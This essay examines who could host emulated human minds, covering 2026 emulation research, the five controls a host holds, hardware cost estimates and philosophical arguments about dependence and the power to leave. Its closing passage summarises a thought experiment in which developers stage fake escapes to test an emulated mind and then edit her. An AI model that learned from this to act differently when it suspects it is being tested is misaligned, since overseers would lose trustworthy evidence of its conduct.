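# Publicly provided compute for running emulated minds

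## What it means to host an emulated mind, and the forms public hosting could take

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and internal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If somebody does, the resulting mind will exist only while computers run it, and whoever operates those computers (its host) will be able to stop it, slow it down, copy it or alter it. The obvious candidate for host is a company with a data centre. Alternatives include public provision, meaning computing that a government or other public body pays for, and hardware that its users own and govern together.

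### Scanning, modelling, running

Emulation is a stricter term than simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that it was missing.

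Researchers start by recording a living brain's activity with electrodes, or with microscopes that detect light from neurons engineered to glow when they fire. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. This yields a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Modellers then give each neuron an equation. In the simplest common one, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, inputs add up, the total drains away over time, and the neuron fires whenever the total passes a threshold. Running the model means computing all these equations step after step, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

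Mapping a brain with anything like present methods destroys it, so someone who went through the process would have no body to go back to and would depend on a host from the first moment.

### Where the field stands in late 2026

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have a complete wiring diagram of them, but nobody has emulated its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. The missing data are hard to get. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons, and only in animals held still. One integrated model of the worm, its body and its surroundings produces lifelike zigzag crawling, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors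 to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of that one kind of behaviour, not of the whole nervous system. At the end of 2025, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, stated that no validated working model of any brain existed.

In March 2026, Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company had connected a fly's connectome to a simulated body and achieved "91% behavior accuracy" with integrate-and-fire neurons. Andregg acknowledged that the team could not trace the real motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the model could not form long-term memories.

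Neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded", and some of them accused Eon of gross misrepresentation, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The most detailed rebuttal came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants emulation to succeed. It argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model acted as a switch for behaviour somebody else had programmed. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the same point by experiment. For *The digital sphinx*, they attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

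The sphinx's peer reviewers agreed with the target but wanted controls, such as a run with the connectome shuffled, to show whether the wiring affected the behaviour. In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on a simulated fly in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They took a connectome of 172,433 neurons covering both brain and nerve cord, left every parameter at its previously published value, trained nothing, and let the network steer a simulated body through nine walled arenas towards 32 sources of odour. The fly reached 95% of the sources with the measured wiring, and 18% when the connections were shuffled in a way that preserved the number and signs of each neuron's connections.

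That is much better evidence than a video, but it still falls well short of an emulation. Only seven of the 15 known neural pathways the team tested passed outright. An odour activated 68% of the cells in the fly's main learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the modellers reduced one class of synapse to 0.15 of its strength. The body still turned motor signals into steps by a fixed rule. Minnick and colleagues also credit a computing network supported by the US National Science Foundation, so public machines already host the nearest thing there is to an emulated fly. When hobbyists got a newly released male fly connectome to "play" video games in September, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

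Human brains are much harder to emulate. The closest attempt, which Schons describes, was in 2024, when a Fudan University team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), in The Transmitter, describes a project that Stanford scientists began in November 2026 to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data they plan to collect over five years. Such a model could simulate the brain very well without being an emulation. Januszewski and Jain write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that modelling the whole human brain "remains out of reach". Schons expects the first human emulation within decades, but not within a few years. Either judgement could soon be outdated, because AI tools are taking over what has been the slowest step in mapping a brain, checking the traced neurons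 by hand.

A gaming computer can run a fly-sized model, but Schons estimates that a human-scale one would probably need all the computing power of a large data centre. Unless that requirement falls a great deal, the first emulated people will not own the machines they run on.

### Why some people want emulations, and why the host matters to them

Most of the motives for this research come from medicine and basic neuroscience. A smaller group sees emulation as a route to safe advanced AI. They argue that engineers do not know how to give an artificial system human values, whereas a faithful copy of a decent person would have them from the start. Andregg makes this case to the public, describing an upload as "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions" and fast enough to keep up with machines. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a more modest possibility, that AI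 built on the brain's architecture might be easier to align. Schons began with the safety motive but has grown less sure of it because ordinary AI is advancing so fast.

Even if the reasoning is right about the copy, it leaves out the host. Andregg lists being "editable" among an upload's attractions, and whoever runs the machine has the easiest access to the editing tools. An emulation of a scrupulous person stays scrupulous only if nobody with that access wants to change that. Copying makes the host's choices matter more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software can be reproduced exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware for it, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* concludes that one uploaded brain could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. The host would decide whose brain that was, how many copies ran and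 what they worked on. The safety plan therefore needs a trustworthy host at least as much as a trustworthy person to scan.

### Five controls

Running an emulation involves several powers that different people could hold. For example, an emulated translator, Marta, who works for clients over the internet and wants to be left alone, is subject to five controls. Anyone who holds even one of them can stop her or make her do as she is told.

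1. The machines and their power supply. The operator of the building can switch off the racks, and the electricity company can do it from outside. Marta would feel nothing and have no chance to protest. Whether she has died or merely paused depends on whether a saved copy survives, and a credible threat to pull the plug may be all that a blackmailer needs.

2. The schedule, meaning the software that decides which jobs run and what share of the processors each one gets. At a hundredth of normal speed Marta needs more than four days to do an hour's work, and her clients leave. If the hardware is fast enough, the host could also cut her connections and run her at a thousand times normal speed, and a weekend would last her about five and a half years, alone.

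3. The stored copy and its encryption keys. A stopped emulation cannot type in a password, so somebody else has to be able to unlock the file. If that person refuses, every machine may be in working order and Marta still never restarts. A hostile keyholder could start a second Marta elsewhere, try threats on her until one worked, and then use it on the first.

4. The money. Chips and electricity cost something every month. Whoever pays can let the bill lapse without touching a switch, or can tell Marta to work nights in return for the next payment.

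5. The law that binds the host. A court order can force a perfectly willing host to shut Marta down or hand over her file. A statute that counts her as somebody's property would work more quietly, since she could then neither sue nor sign a lease on another machine.

JURIST (2021), in a commentary on the television series *Upload*, argued that courts could deny legal personhood to uploaded minds even if they were as conscious and capable as living people, and that one-sided contracts with technology companies could still bind them after death. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* predicts that, unless something prevents it, some people will torment digital minds on their own computers simply because they can.

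### Four arrangements

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for hosting emulations on public machines. People who write about public computing assume its users are researchers and companies. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethical and social questions out of their survey, and the Carboncopies Foundation is still working on an ethics framework that will cover access and consent. The arrangements compared here therefore come from computing programmes with other purposes, with an emulation in place of the user.

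"Public" has several meanings, so for an emulation it is more useful to ask who holds each control. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) defines public compute loosely, as any scheme that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing. By that definition, a scheme can be public even if the government holds only the fourth control, the money. The paper reserves "public ownership" for cases in which the government directly owns and controls the assets. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) describes a "gradient of publicness" that runs from private to public according to openness, governance and values.

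In a private cloud, a company owns the machines and rents out time on them by contract. The emulation, or someone acting for it, is a customer.

In the second arrangement, the state owns and runs the machines, as with the US Department of Energy's supercomputers and parts of Europe's EuroHPC programme. Users do not normally buy time. They apply for an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time. This suits a climate model, but an emulated person would have to keep renewing the allocation to go on running.

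Under public purchase, private companies own the machines and the government pays for time on them, through vouchers or bulk contracts. India's national AI programme issues such vouchers. Davies and Vipra warn that these schemes may subsidise the dominant companies without reducing dependence on them. An emulation run on a voucher would depend on those companies too.

A user-owned commons is hardware that belongs to the people who use it, under rules they can change. It differs from what Davies and Vipra call decentralised provision, in which public money supports a network of smaller data centres whose owners may be cities or companies rather than the users. In a commons for emulations, the members would be the emulations, perhaps along with living relatives or future uploads. This only works if the law lets emulations own property. Where it does not, they are legally part of the equipment,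 and a human trustee holds the shares.

| Arrangement | Machines and power | Schedule | Stored copy and keys | Money | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud | Company | Company | Company, or a keyholder the customer picks | Customer, at the company's price | Government |
| State-owned and state-run | Government | Government, through allocations | Government, unless statute gives the keys to someone else | Government | Government |
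| Public purchase of private time | Company | Company, within the terms of a public contract | Company, or a keyholder named in the contract | Government | Government |
| User-owned commons | Members, who still buy electricity | Members | Members | Members | Government |

A public option is a variant of the two arrangements that spend public money. The government offers hosting alongside private companies, so an emulation mistreated by either kind of host has the other to go to. This benefit depends entirely on the emulation actually being able to move, and it is lost if the current host can refuse to release the file.

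Regulation can replace these forms of public hosting or supplement them. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) quotes a definition of public AI that includes both publicly owned infrastructure and utility-style rules for private companies. Such rules leave the machines with their current owners and work only through the fifth control.

### The question in two halves

The first half concerns corporate capture, in which private firms decide, for their own ends, who is run and on what terms. Whether public provision would prevent this probably depends on which controls the firms hand over. As the voucher row of the table shows, a company can receive public money and still keep the machines, the schedule and quite possibly the keys.

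Government already controls the law in every row of the table. A private cloud at least divides power over Marta between a company and a state. Either can harm her, but each may sometimes hinder the other. State-run machines put all five controls under one government, which could create a chokepoint, a point of control at which one actor can deny service to everyone who depends on it. How bad that is depends on whether the government behaves as a single actor. Courts, legislatures and an independent operating agency could check one another, or whoever wins the next election could control them all.

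## Engineering estimates: how much hardware one emulation would need

How much the choice of host matters depends on how much hardware an emulation needs. A relative could host one that runs on a computer in a spare room, without help from a company or a ministry, but only a few organisations in the world could host one that fills a data centre. Published estimates are wide enough to allow either, because nobody knows how much of a brain's detail an emulation has to copy.

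### Operations first, then memory

Engineers estimate the hardware for one emulation from the processing speed and memory it needs. The speed is the number of parts in the model (neurons, synapses or pieces of neurons) multiplied by the arithmetic operations each part takes per update and by the number of updates per second. The memory is the number of parts multiplied by the bytes needed to store each part's current state. The host needs enough chips to meet whichever requirement takes more of them.

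Schons estimates that a simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it would need between 8.6 × 10^16 and 8.6 × 10^17 operations a second, and between 86 and 8,600 terabytes of memory. Machines can be compared in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100. This common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. Meeting the arithmetic requirement would take 1,300 to 13,000 of these chips, and meeting the memory requirement would take 1,100 to 107,500. Schons's own round figure is 20,000 processors for a human model with the simplest neurons, and about 20 for a mouse.

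Nvidia advertises much higher speeds for the H100. Zanichelli and colleagues use these speeds, which work out at 10^15 operations a second per chip, when they compare a human emulation with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that the company xAI assembled. The chips only reach that speed when they multiply large, dense grids of numbers, as AI models do. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a brain model uses the chips less efficiently, and 67 trillion operations a second is the safer figure.

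### Fifteen orders of magnitude

The widest range comes from the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They listed the levels of detail at which an emulation might work and estimated the computing power needed. The least demanding level with an estimate models the brain as 100 million groups of cells with 10^13 connections between them. At one operation per connection and 100 updates a second, it takes 10^15 operations a second. Modelling individual spiking neurons takes 10^18, and dividing each neuron into compartments takes 10^22. Tracking the protein complexes inside every compartment takes 10^30. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the range only up to 10^30, but the roadmap has one more level, which tracks every molecule and takes 10^43.

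The low end of this range is a poor guide to the hardware needed to host a particular person. It assumes a model of cell groups, which contains no individual neurons, so it is hard to see where that person's memories would be stored.

Sandberg and Bostrom also predicted when $1 million would buy each level. Their cautious date for 10^15 operations was 2023, which was about right. That takes 15 H100s, and Spheron, a company that rents out chips, puts the price of one card at $25,000 to $35,000 in *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). They expected the same money to buy 8,000 terabytes of memory, enough for the spiking level, by 2019. Buying that much memory as H100 cards in 2026 would cost at least $2.5 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because ordinary memory is cheaper, though slower, but so far memory has been a harder problem than processing, the reverse of what Sandberg and Bostrom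 expected.

Zanichelli and colleagues show that processing power has grown much faster than memory. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only about 540 times the memory. The links between chips have also improved more slowly than the chips themselves, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

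### The 2025 scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues replace the long list of levels with two reference scenarios. The simple scenario uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that deliver a pulse of fixed shape. The detailed scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, models the flow of ions through its membrane, and includes synapses that weaken with use and recover over a few seconds.

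Synapses account for most of the computation in the detailed scenario. Each of the roughly 170 trillion synapses takes about eight operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Neurons add only about 2%. Running the emulation would take about 209,000 H100s, twice as many as the original Colossus cluster had.

Both scenarios leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole regions behave. They also leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that scientists think underlie learning. Without long-term plasticity, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge, an emulation could not form new memories. Marta could finish translating a sentence, but a week later she would not remember doing so, or what her host had done to her in the meantime. The estimates cover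 only running a model. Fitting it to a real brain beforehand could take much more computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

The estimate of 209,000 chips includes unnecessary work. If a neuron fires about once a second, nearly all of the 10,000 updates per second to its synapses occur when no spike has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At about 100 operations per spike, the synapses then need 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second and the neurons still need 3 × 10^17, so in the best case the total falls to the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the reduction is smaller in dense networks with many spikes, because keeping track of the events becomes a large task itself, and most software for graphics processors does not yet support the method.

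### Why memory sets the size of the machine

An event-driven program still has to store the idle synapses. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), which fills the memory of 34,000 H100s. Long-term learning needs extra records for each synapse, such as its recent activity, which roughly doubles the total to 5.4 petabytes, or 68,000 chips. Storing most of the numbers at half the usual precision cuts that by about a third, to 3.6 petabytes, or 45,000 chips.

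A reasonable range for one emulation that can learn is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 in the middle. The memory of 20,000 chips totals 1.6 petabytes. To fit an emulation into that, engineers would have to delete somewhat more than half of its synapses, starting with the weakest. To fit it on 10,000 chips, they would have to delete nearly four in five. There is some basis for this, since a minority of strong synapses carries much of the signal. But nobody has shown that it works in a detailed brain model, let alone that it would leave a person's memories intact. If it doesn't work, one emulation would need 40,000 chips or more. Schons's figure of 20,000 is for much simpler neurons, so its agreement with the middle of this range is partly luck.

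Even the number of synapses is uncertain. The 2008 roadmap uses 10^15, about six times the figure assumed here. If the roadmap's number is right, the central estimate rises to nearly 120,000 chips.

| Model of a human brain | Operations per second | H100s for the operations | Memory (terabytes) | H100s for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell groups (Future of Humanity Institute) | 10^15 | 15 | 50 | 625 |
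| Spiking neurons (Future of Humanity Institute) | 10^18 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Neurons in compartments (Future of Humanity Institute) | 10^22 | 150 million | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| Detailed scenario (Zanichelli and colleagues), every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 | 2,700 | 34,000 |
| Detailed scenario with learning, event-driven, half precision, no synapses deleted | about 3 × 10^17 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 45,000 |

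### The one full-size trial

The Fudan University simulation is the best test of these estimates so far. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Their combined memory equals that of about 2,800 H100s. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest case. At these speeds, an hour of Marta's thinking would take about three to five days.

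The team kept the model this small by giving each neuron an average of about 550 synapses, or 47.8 trillion in total, when real neurons have thousands each. The synapses never changed, so the model could not learn. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same platform, attributes the limits to memory size and data transfer between chips and memory rather than arithmetic.

Lu and colleagues fitted the model to brain scans of one of the authors and matched the resting signal with a correlation of 0.93. When they gave the model the signal recorded from one visual area as the author looked at pictures, the average correlation over the whole brain was 0.53. That is a respectable result for neuroscience, but matching blood flow in a scanner is far from reproducing a person.

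Wang and Aimone (2024) comment on the work in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. They estimate that it covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses using about a tenth of the arithmetic capacity of an exascale machine, which performs 10^18 operations a second. They conclude that the largest existing supercomputers have roughly the capacity needed to simulate every synapse. They also expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their inputs, could increase the computation needed far beyond what such machines can provide.

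No one has yet run a human-scale model in real time, and going much faster looks very hard. The detailed scenario advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish a step before any of them can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step, even at half precision. Real time allows 100 microseconds per step, but ten times human speed would allow only 10. A hundred times human speed would allow one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. A host with this kind of hardware could not run Marta fast enough for her to experience years in a weekend.

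Slowing down an emulated person is easy, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, because the emulation takes up the same amount of memory at any speed. A host short of memory would do better to run people in turns and keep those waiting on disk.

### What a year would cost

At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million for a year of continuous running. That was a fair price at the beginning of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rate on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and capacity without a contract sold out. Prices have kept rising since. IntuitionLabs, which checks providers' price lists, found that Amazon's prepaid blocks rose from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), another rental company's guide, updated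 in November, cites a market median of about $3.39. At that price, Marta costs $67,800 an hour, or $594 million a year. A customer who wanted 20,000 chips for years could probably negotiate a discount, but providers might not have that many available.

The chips alone would cost $500 million to $700 million. A host would also have to pay for servers, a building, electricity and staff, but at current rental prices, buying would probably still cost less than renting within a few years. This is an argument against governments renting time on private hardware, since they would pay roughly the price of the chips every year.

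Existing public budgets are small compared with these sums. The five-year, $35 million award for the operations centre of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, would run Marta for 36 days at $2 per chip-hour and for about 22 days at the November median. A site with 100,000 H100-class processors, roughly the scale the European Union has in mind for its AI gigafactories, would hold five people. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for three people if deleting synapses works and for one if it does not. The *AI 2027* forecast projected a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If all of them ran only emulations, they would hold 2,000 people.

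Marta could not earn enough as a translator to pay for this. If a senior professional costs $200 an hour, running Marta would cost more than 300 times as much for the same work, and the same chips could run over a thousand copies of a large AI model. At these prices, companies would lose money on every emulated worker, contrary to the usual fear that corporate hosts would mass-produce cheap ones. A company might still host someone for research, for publicity or because its founder wanted to live on. Marta would then depend on the company's continued interest in her, a weaker position than a profitable employee's.

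### If 10^15 operations were enough

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. If an emulation could run on that, the chips would cost $375,000 to $525,000, about the price of a house in many cities. A family could then own the machine outright and would not need a large host.

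| | 20,000 chips at $2 an hour | 20,000 chips at $3.39 | 625 chips at $3.39 | 15 chips at $3.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $40,000 | $67,800 | $2,100 | $51 |
| One year | $350 million | $594 million | $19 million | $445,000 |
| How long $35 million lasts | 36 days | 22 days | 1.9 years | 79 years |
| People in a 100,000-chip site | 5 | 5 | 160 | 6,700 |
| Price of the chips | $500–700 million | $500–700 million | $16–22 million | $375,000–525,000 |

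Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's performance at tasks using any software that works, rather than to emulate a particular brain. A machine could meet that standard by translating as well as Marta does without being Marta. Carlsmith also assumes that the machine has all the memory it needs. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes, or 14 bytes per neuron, which is enough to list only two or three of the thousands of other neurons each one connects to. The roadmap's cell-group model runs at the same 10^15 operations but needs 625 chips for its memory. Storing even one bit for each of 170 trillion synapses would take about 270 chips.

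Engineers might avoid this by training a small network to imitate the full emulation of Marta, though the copy might only be a simulation of her, not an emulation. Somebody would also have to run the full-size version first to train the copy, perhaps through years of her experience if the copy is to change with age as she would. So even if Marta eventually ran on a machine in the spare room, she would probably have started out in a data centre.

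### Scarcity and the case for a public host

If emulations are cheap, public hosting is a minor service. Like a public library, it would help people who cannot afford their own machine. A bad public host would do limited harm because most people would not depend on it. The law and the stored copies would still matter, but neither companies nor governments could use a shortage of hardware to control anyone.

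At 625 chips per person, the hardware for one emulation would cost $16 million, which few families could afford. A government could build a site for 160 people for about the price of four or five large supercomputers, and could offer places to people whom no company would take.

If one emulation needed 20,000 chips, a public host could admit only a handful of people. It might still be the only host that would take someone without a rich patron, so it would matter enormously to those few. But an allocation committee with five places would in effect decide who goes on existing, and the applicants it turned down would have almost nowhere else to go. Public ownership would take that decision away from a company, but the power to make it would be just as concentrated.

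The expensive case is more likely for the first emulations. Most estimates that keep individual neurons and a realistic number of synapses call for tens of thousands of chips, and the estimates for hardware that would fit in a house leave out most of what would make the emulation a particular person. Costs should fall eventually. At the rate the 2008 roadmap assumed for memory, a tenfold improvement every 4.8 years, a $600 million machine would cost $600,000 after about 14 years. But memory has improved more slowly than that, and chip rents rose through 2026, so the first emulated people should expect to depend on a large host for more than 14 years.

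## Philosophical arguments: dependence on a single host and the power to leave

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed that an emulated person should own the hardware it runs on, or at least have legal protection for it, because that hardware is in a sense the person's body. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes the worry behind this proposal, which is that anyone with access to the system can erase an emulation or change its mental states, and can copy it without its ever finding out. The premise, which Sandberg gave in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is that if emulation is possible at all, an emulation could plausibly have a mind and moral rights.

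If Marta, the emulated translator, owned the machines she runs on, she would control them, their schedule and the keys to her own file. A creditor could seize them, though, if she fell behind on her electricity bills. Creditors can't seize a person's body, so treating her hardware like a body would mean giving her a stronger right than ordinary property, one that stops creditors from taking it. But then no bank would accept the hardware as security for a loan, and hardly anyone could afford the chips without a loan. Legal protection on someone else's machine, like a tenant's protection against eviction, would be available to more people, but it would protect them only as far as the courts enforced it.

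### When dependence becomes vulnerability

Chomanski takes a definition of vulnerability from Vrousalis's *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), a paper about capitalists and workers. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from the other person, and that person is free to withhold it. Marta needs processor time, only her host can supply it, and the host can stop at any time unless a law or contract prevents it.

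Vrousalis distinguishes this from exposure to accidents. People stuck in a deep pit are at risk from mudslides whether or not anyone else is around. If someone at the top has a rope, the people below are also vulnerable to that person, who decides whether to throw it. For Marta, a cooling failure is like the mudslide, and an operator who declines to restart her is like the person with the rope. Changing who owns the data centre mostly affects her vulnerability to the operator.

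Vrousalis offers the three conditions as sufficient for vulnerability. Chomanski restates them as "if and only if", which taken literally would mean that Marta stops being vulnerable as soon as a second host opens. He avoids this by treating each condition as a matter of degree. She is less vulnerable if more hosts could take her, if what a host can withhold matters less to her, or if the host has less freedom to withhold it. A securely stored copy would make being switched off matter less to her, and published rules and a right of appeal limit the host's discretion. A public host could provide all of these protections and still be the only host available to her.

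Chomanski points out that extra hosts help only if they decide independently. Vrousalis lets the parties in the definition be groups or coalitions, so three companies that follow the same ministry's orders count as one host. But some dependence between hosts is useful. Chomanski notes in passing that a person is safer if one provider becomes more willing to help as another becomes less willing. A public host with a duty to take people whom companies turn away would be such a provider.

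### The genie and the regulator

Chomanski then asks whether anyone may create a person this vulnerable, and uses invented cases to answer. In one, a genie offers a man called Balthasar a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop. The genie will let it grow into a child with a high chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that can change the child's personality, intelligence and moods, or kill the child at the press of a button. Only Balthasar will control the device, even after the child grows up.

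In one version of the story, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible there for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. In another version, nearly everyone is selfish and many people enjoy making others suffer. Accepting would be wrong there, and an inspectorate would not help, because equally depraved people would staff it. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether it is permissible to create an emulation depends largely on what the people around it will probably do with their power.

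The verdict on the just world is open to dispute. Philosophers in the republican tradition define freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. On that view, Balthasar's ward is unfree even if Balthasar never touches the button, and a host's kindness cannot replace limits on what the host can do. Someone who holds this view will want enforceable rights for Marta however good her host's record is.

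Chomanski objects to the obvious remedy for a world of ordinary people, which is to license the creators of emulations, inspect their work and punish abuse, because the licensers and inspectors would be ordinary people too. If creators are too selfish or ignorant to be trusted with emulations, so are the officials who supervise them. He makes the same objection to Sandberg's proposal, since somebody has to enforce an emulation's property rights. As evidence he cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also notes that researchers have not agreed on workable criteria for judging whether the ethics boards that review experiments on people succeed.

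That evidence suggests that inspection often fails, which is a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. It doesn't suggest that anything else would protect vulnerable people better, and he gives no record of competing private protectors for comparison. If private protectors have an advantage, it is that they lose money when customers leave, not that they employ better people. The case for them therefore depends on customers being able to leave.

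Chomanski also considers a republican reply, taken from the philosopher Frank Lovett, that officials do not have to be exceptionally virtuous if citizens can effectively contest their decisions. He does not rule this out for emulations, but he doubts that voters would bother, because finding out how well a government treats emulated people is difficult, contesting its policies takes time, and most voters know little about even basic policy.

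His doubt is reasonable about elections but weaker about courts, where one determined claimant is enough. He himself describes a suitable procedure for emulated animals, which cannot shop around for protection. Anyone with legal standing could sue on behalf of an abused animal and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give claimants an interest in the abuse continuing, and suggests that liability insurers might develop ways to limit it. Marta would need the same arrangement whenever she was switched off, because a stopped emulation cannot complain, hire a lawyer or apply to another host. If her host were the government, though, it would be the defendant and could also change the law on who may sue.

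### Competing for customers who can pay

Chomanski objects to monopoly, whether a company or a state holds it, and proposes a market in protection. Emulations that earn money would pay agencies to keep them safe. The agencies would look for mistreated emulations, since each one is a possible customer, and might watch for unexplained energy use to find secret laboratories. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete to treat them well in return for their taxes. This second version allows public hosts, as long as their residents can emigrate.

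A protection agency that does not own the machines can move Marta only if her present host releases her file. If the host refuses, the agency needs a court that can compel it, so even a market in protection relies on a shared law on releasing files. The 1.6 petabytes held in the memory of 20,000 chips would cross a 100-gigabit link in about a day and a half. Finding 20,000 idle chips at the other end would be much harder.

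For the power to leave to protect an emulated mind, moving must also count as survival. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that a transfer from one computer to another can give a person what they want from survival, much as waking from a coma does. Someone who believes that the transfer creates a new person would think that the original dies and only a copy escapes.

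The assumption that emulations can earn an income is more problematic. As long as Marta earns only a tiny fraction of what she costs to run, no agency would compete for her business, though several might compete for her patron's. A country looking for tax revenue would not want her to move there.

Cheaper hardware would help, but perhaps less than Chomanski hopes. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) assumes that ems are cheap to make. He forecasts that by the time engineers have scanned about 1,000 people whose copies compete for jobs, and found about as many useful tweaks to their minds, nearly all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, most ems would earn just enough to cover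 energy and rent. In Hanson's earlier chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), most ordinary humans live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Most ems would therefore rent their hardware and have little left to spend on protection, and much of the rent would presumably go to humans. Hanson assumes competitive markets and light regulation from the start, so the book isn't evidence that such markets would treat ems well.

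Vrousalis would also object to Chomanski's remedy. On his account, workers are vulnerable to capitalists because capitalists own the means of production and workers do not, and having several employers to choose from does not change that. Similarly, an emulation with 20 possible hosts can leave any one of them but must still rent from another. Chomanski's remedy protects it from a bad host but does not address its lack of property, which ownership by the emulation itself or by a commons would.

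Caplan (2016), replying to Hanson, expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves. He argues that humans will decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and that they can choose docile people. An employer could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out how well that mind can work, then punish any later copy that does worse. Hanson accepts that slavery would be possible but argues that it would add little profit, because free ems would earn little more than their upkeep. Low wages would weaken employers' motive to enslave ems but would not limit their power to do so. Caplan is untroubled because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

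If he is right about selection, the power to leave would fail because people chosen for docility would not use it. Bostrom and Shulman have a related worry about consent. They warn that if one unusually compliant mind agrees to be copied wherever compliance is in demand, the result could be an enormous exploited underclass whose members have all agreed to the terms.

An emulation might also be wrong about whether it has left. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma who is controlled by a single developer. Its engineers stage fake escapes into the real world to see how she behaves, then erase her memory and adjust her mind if they dislike what she did. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. If Marta were told that she had arrived safely at a new host, she could not check this from the inside. She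 would need confirmation from someone outside whom she had reason to trust.

Emma's developer is a non-profit, and it runs many of these tests to comply with government safety rules. Bradley and Saad present the story as a thought experiment, not a prediction, but it illustrates how mistreatment can arise without a profit motive. A public laboratory under the same rules would have the same reasons to deceive her.

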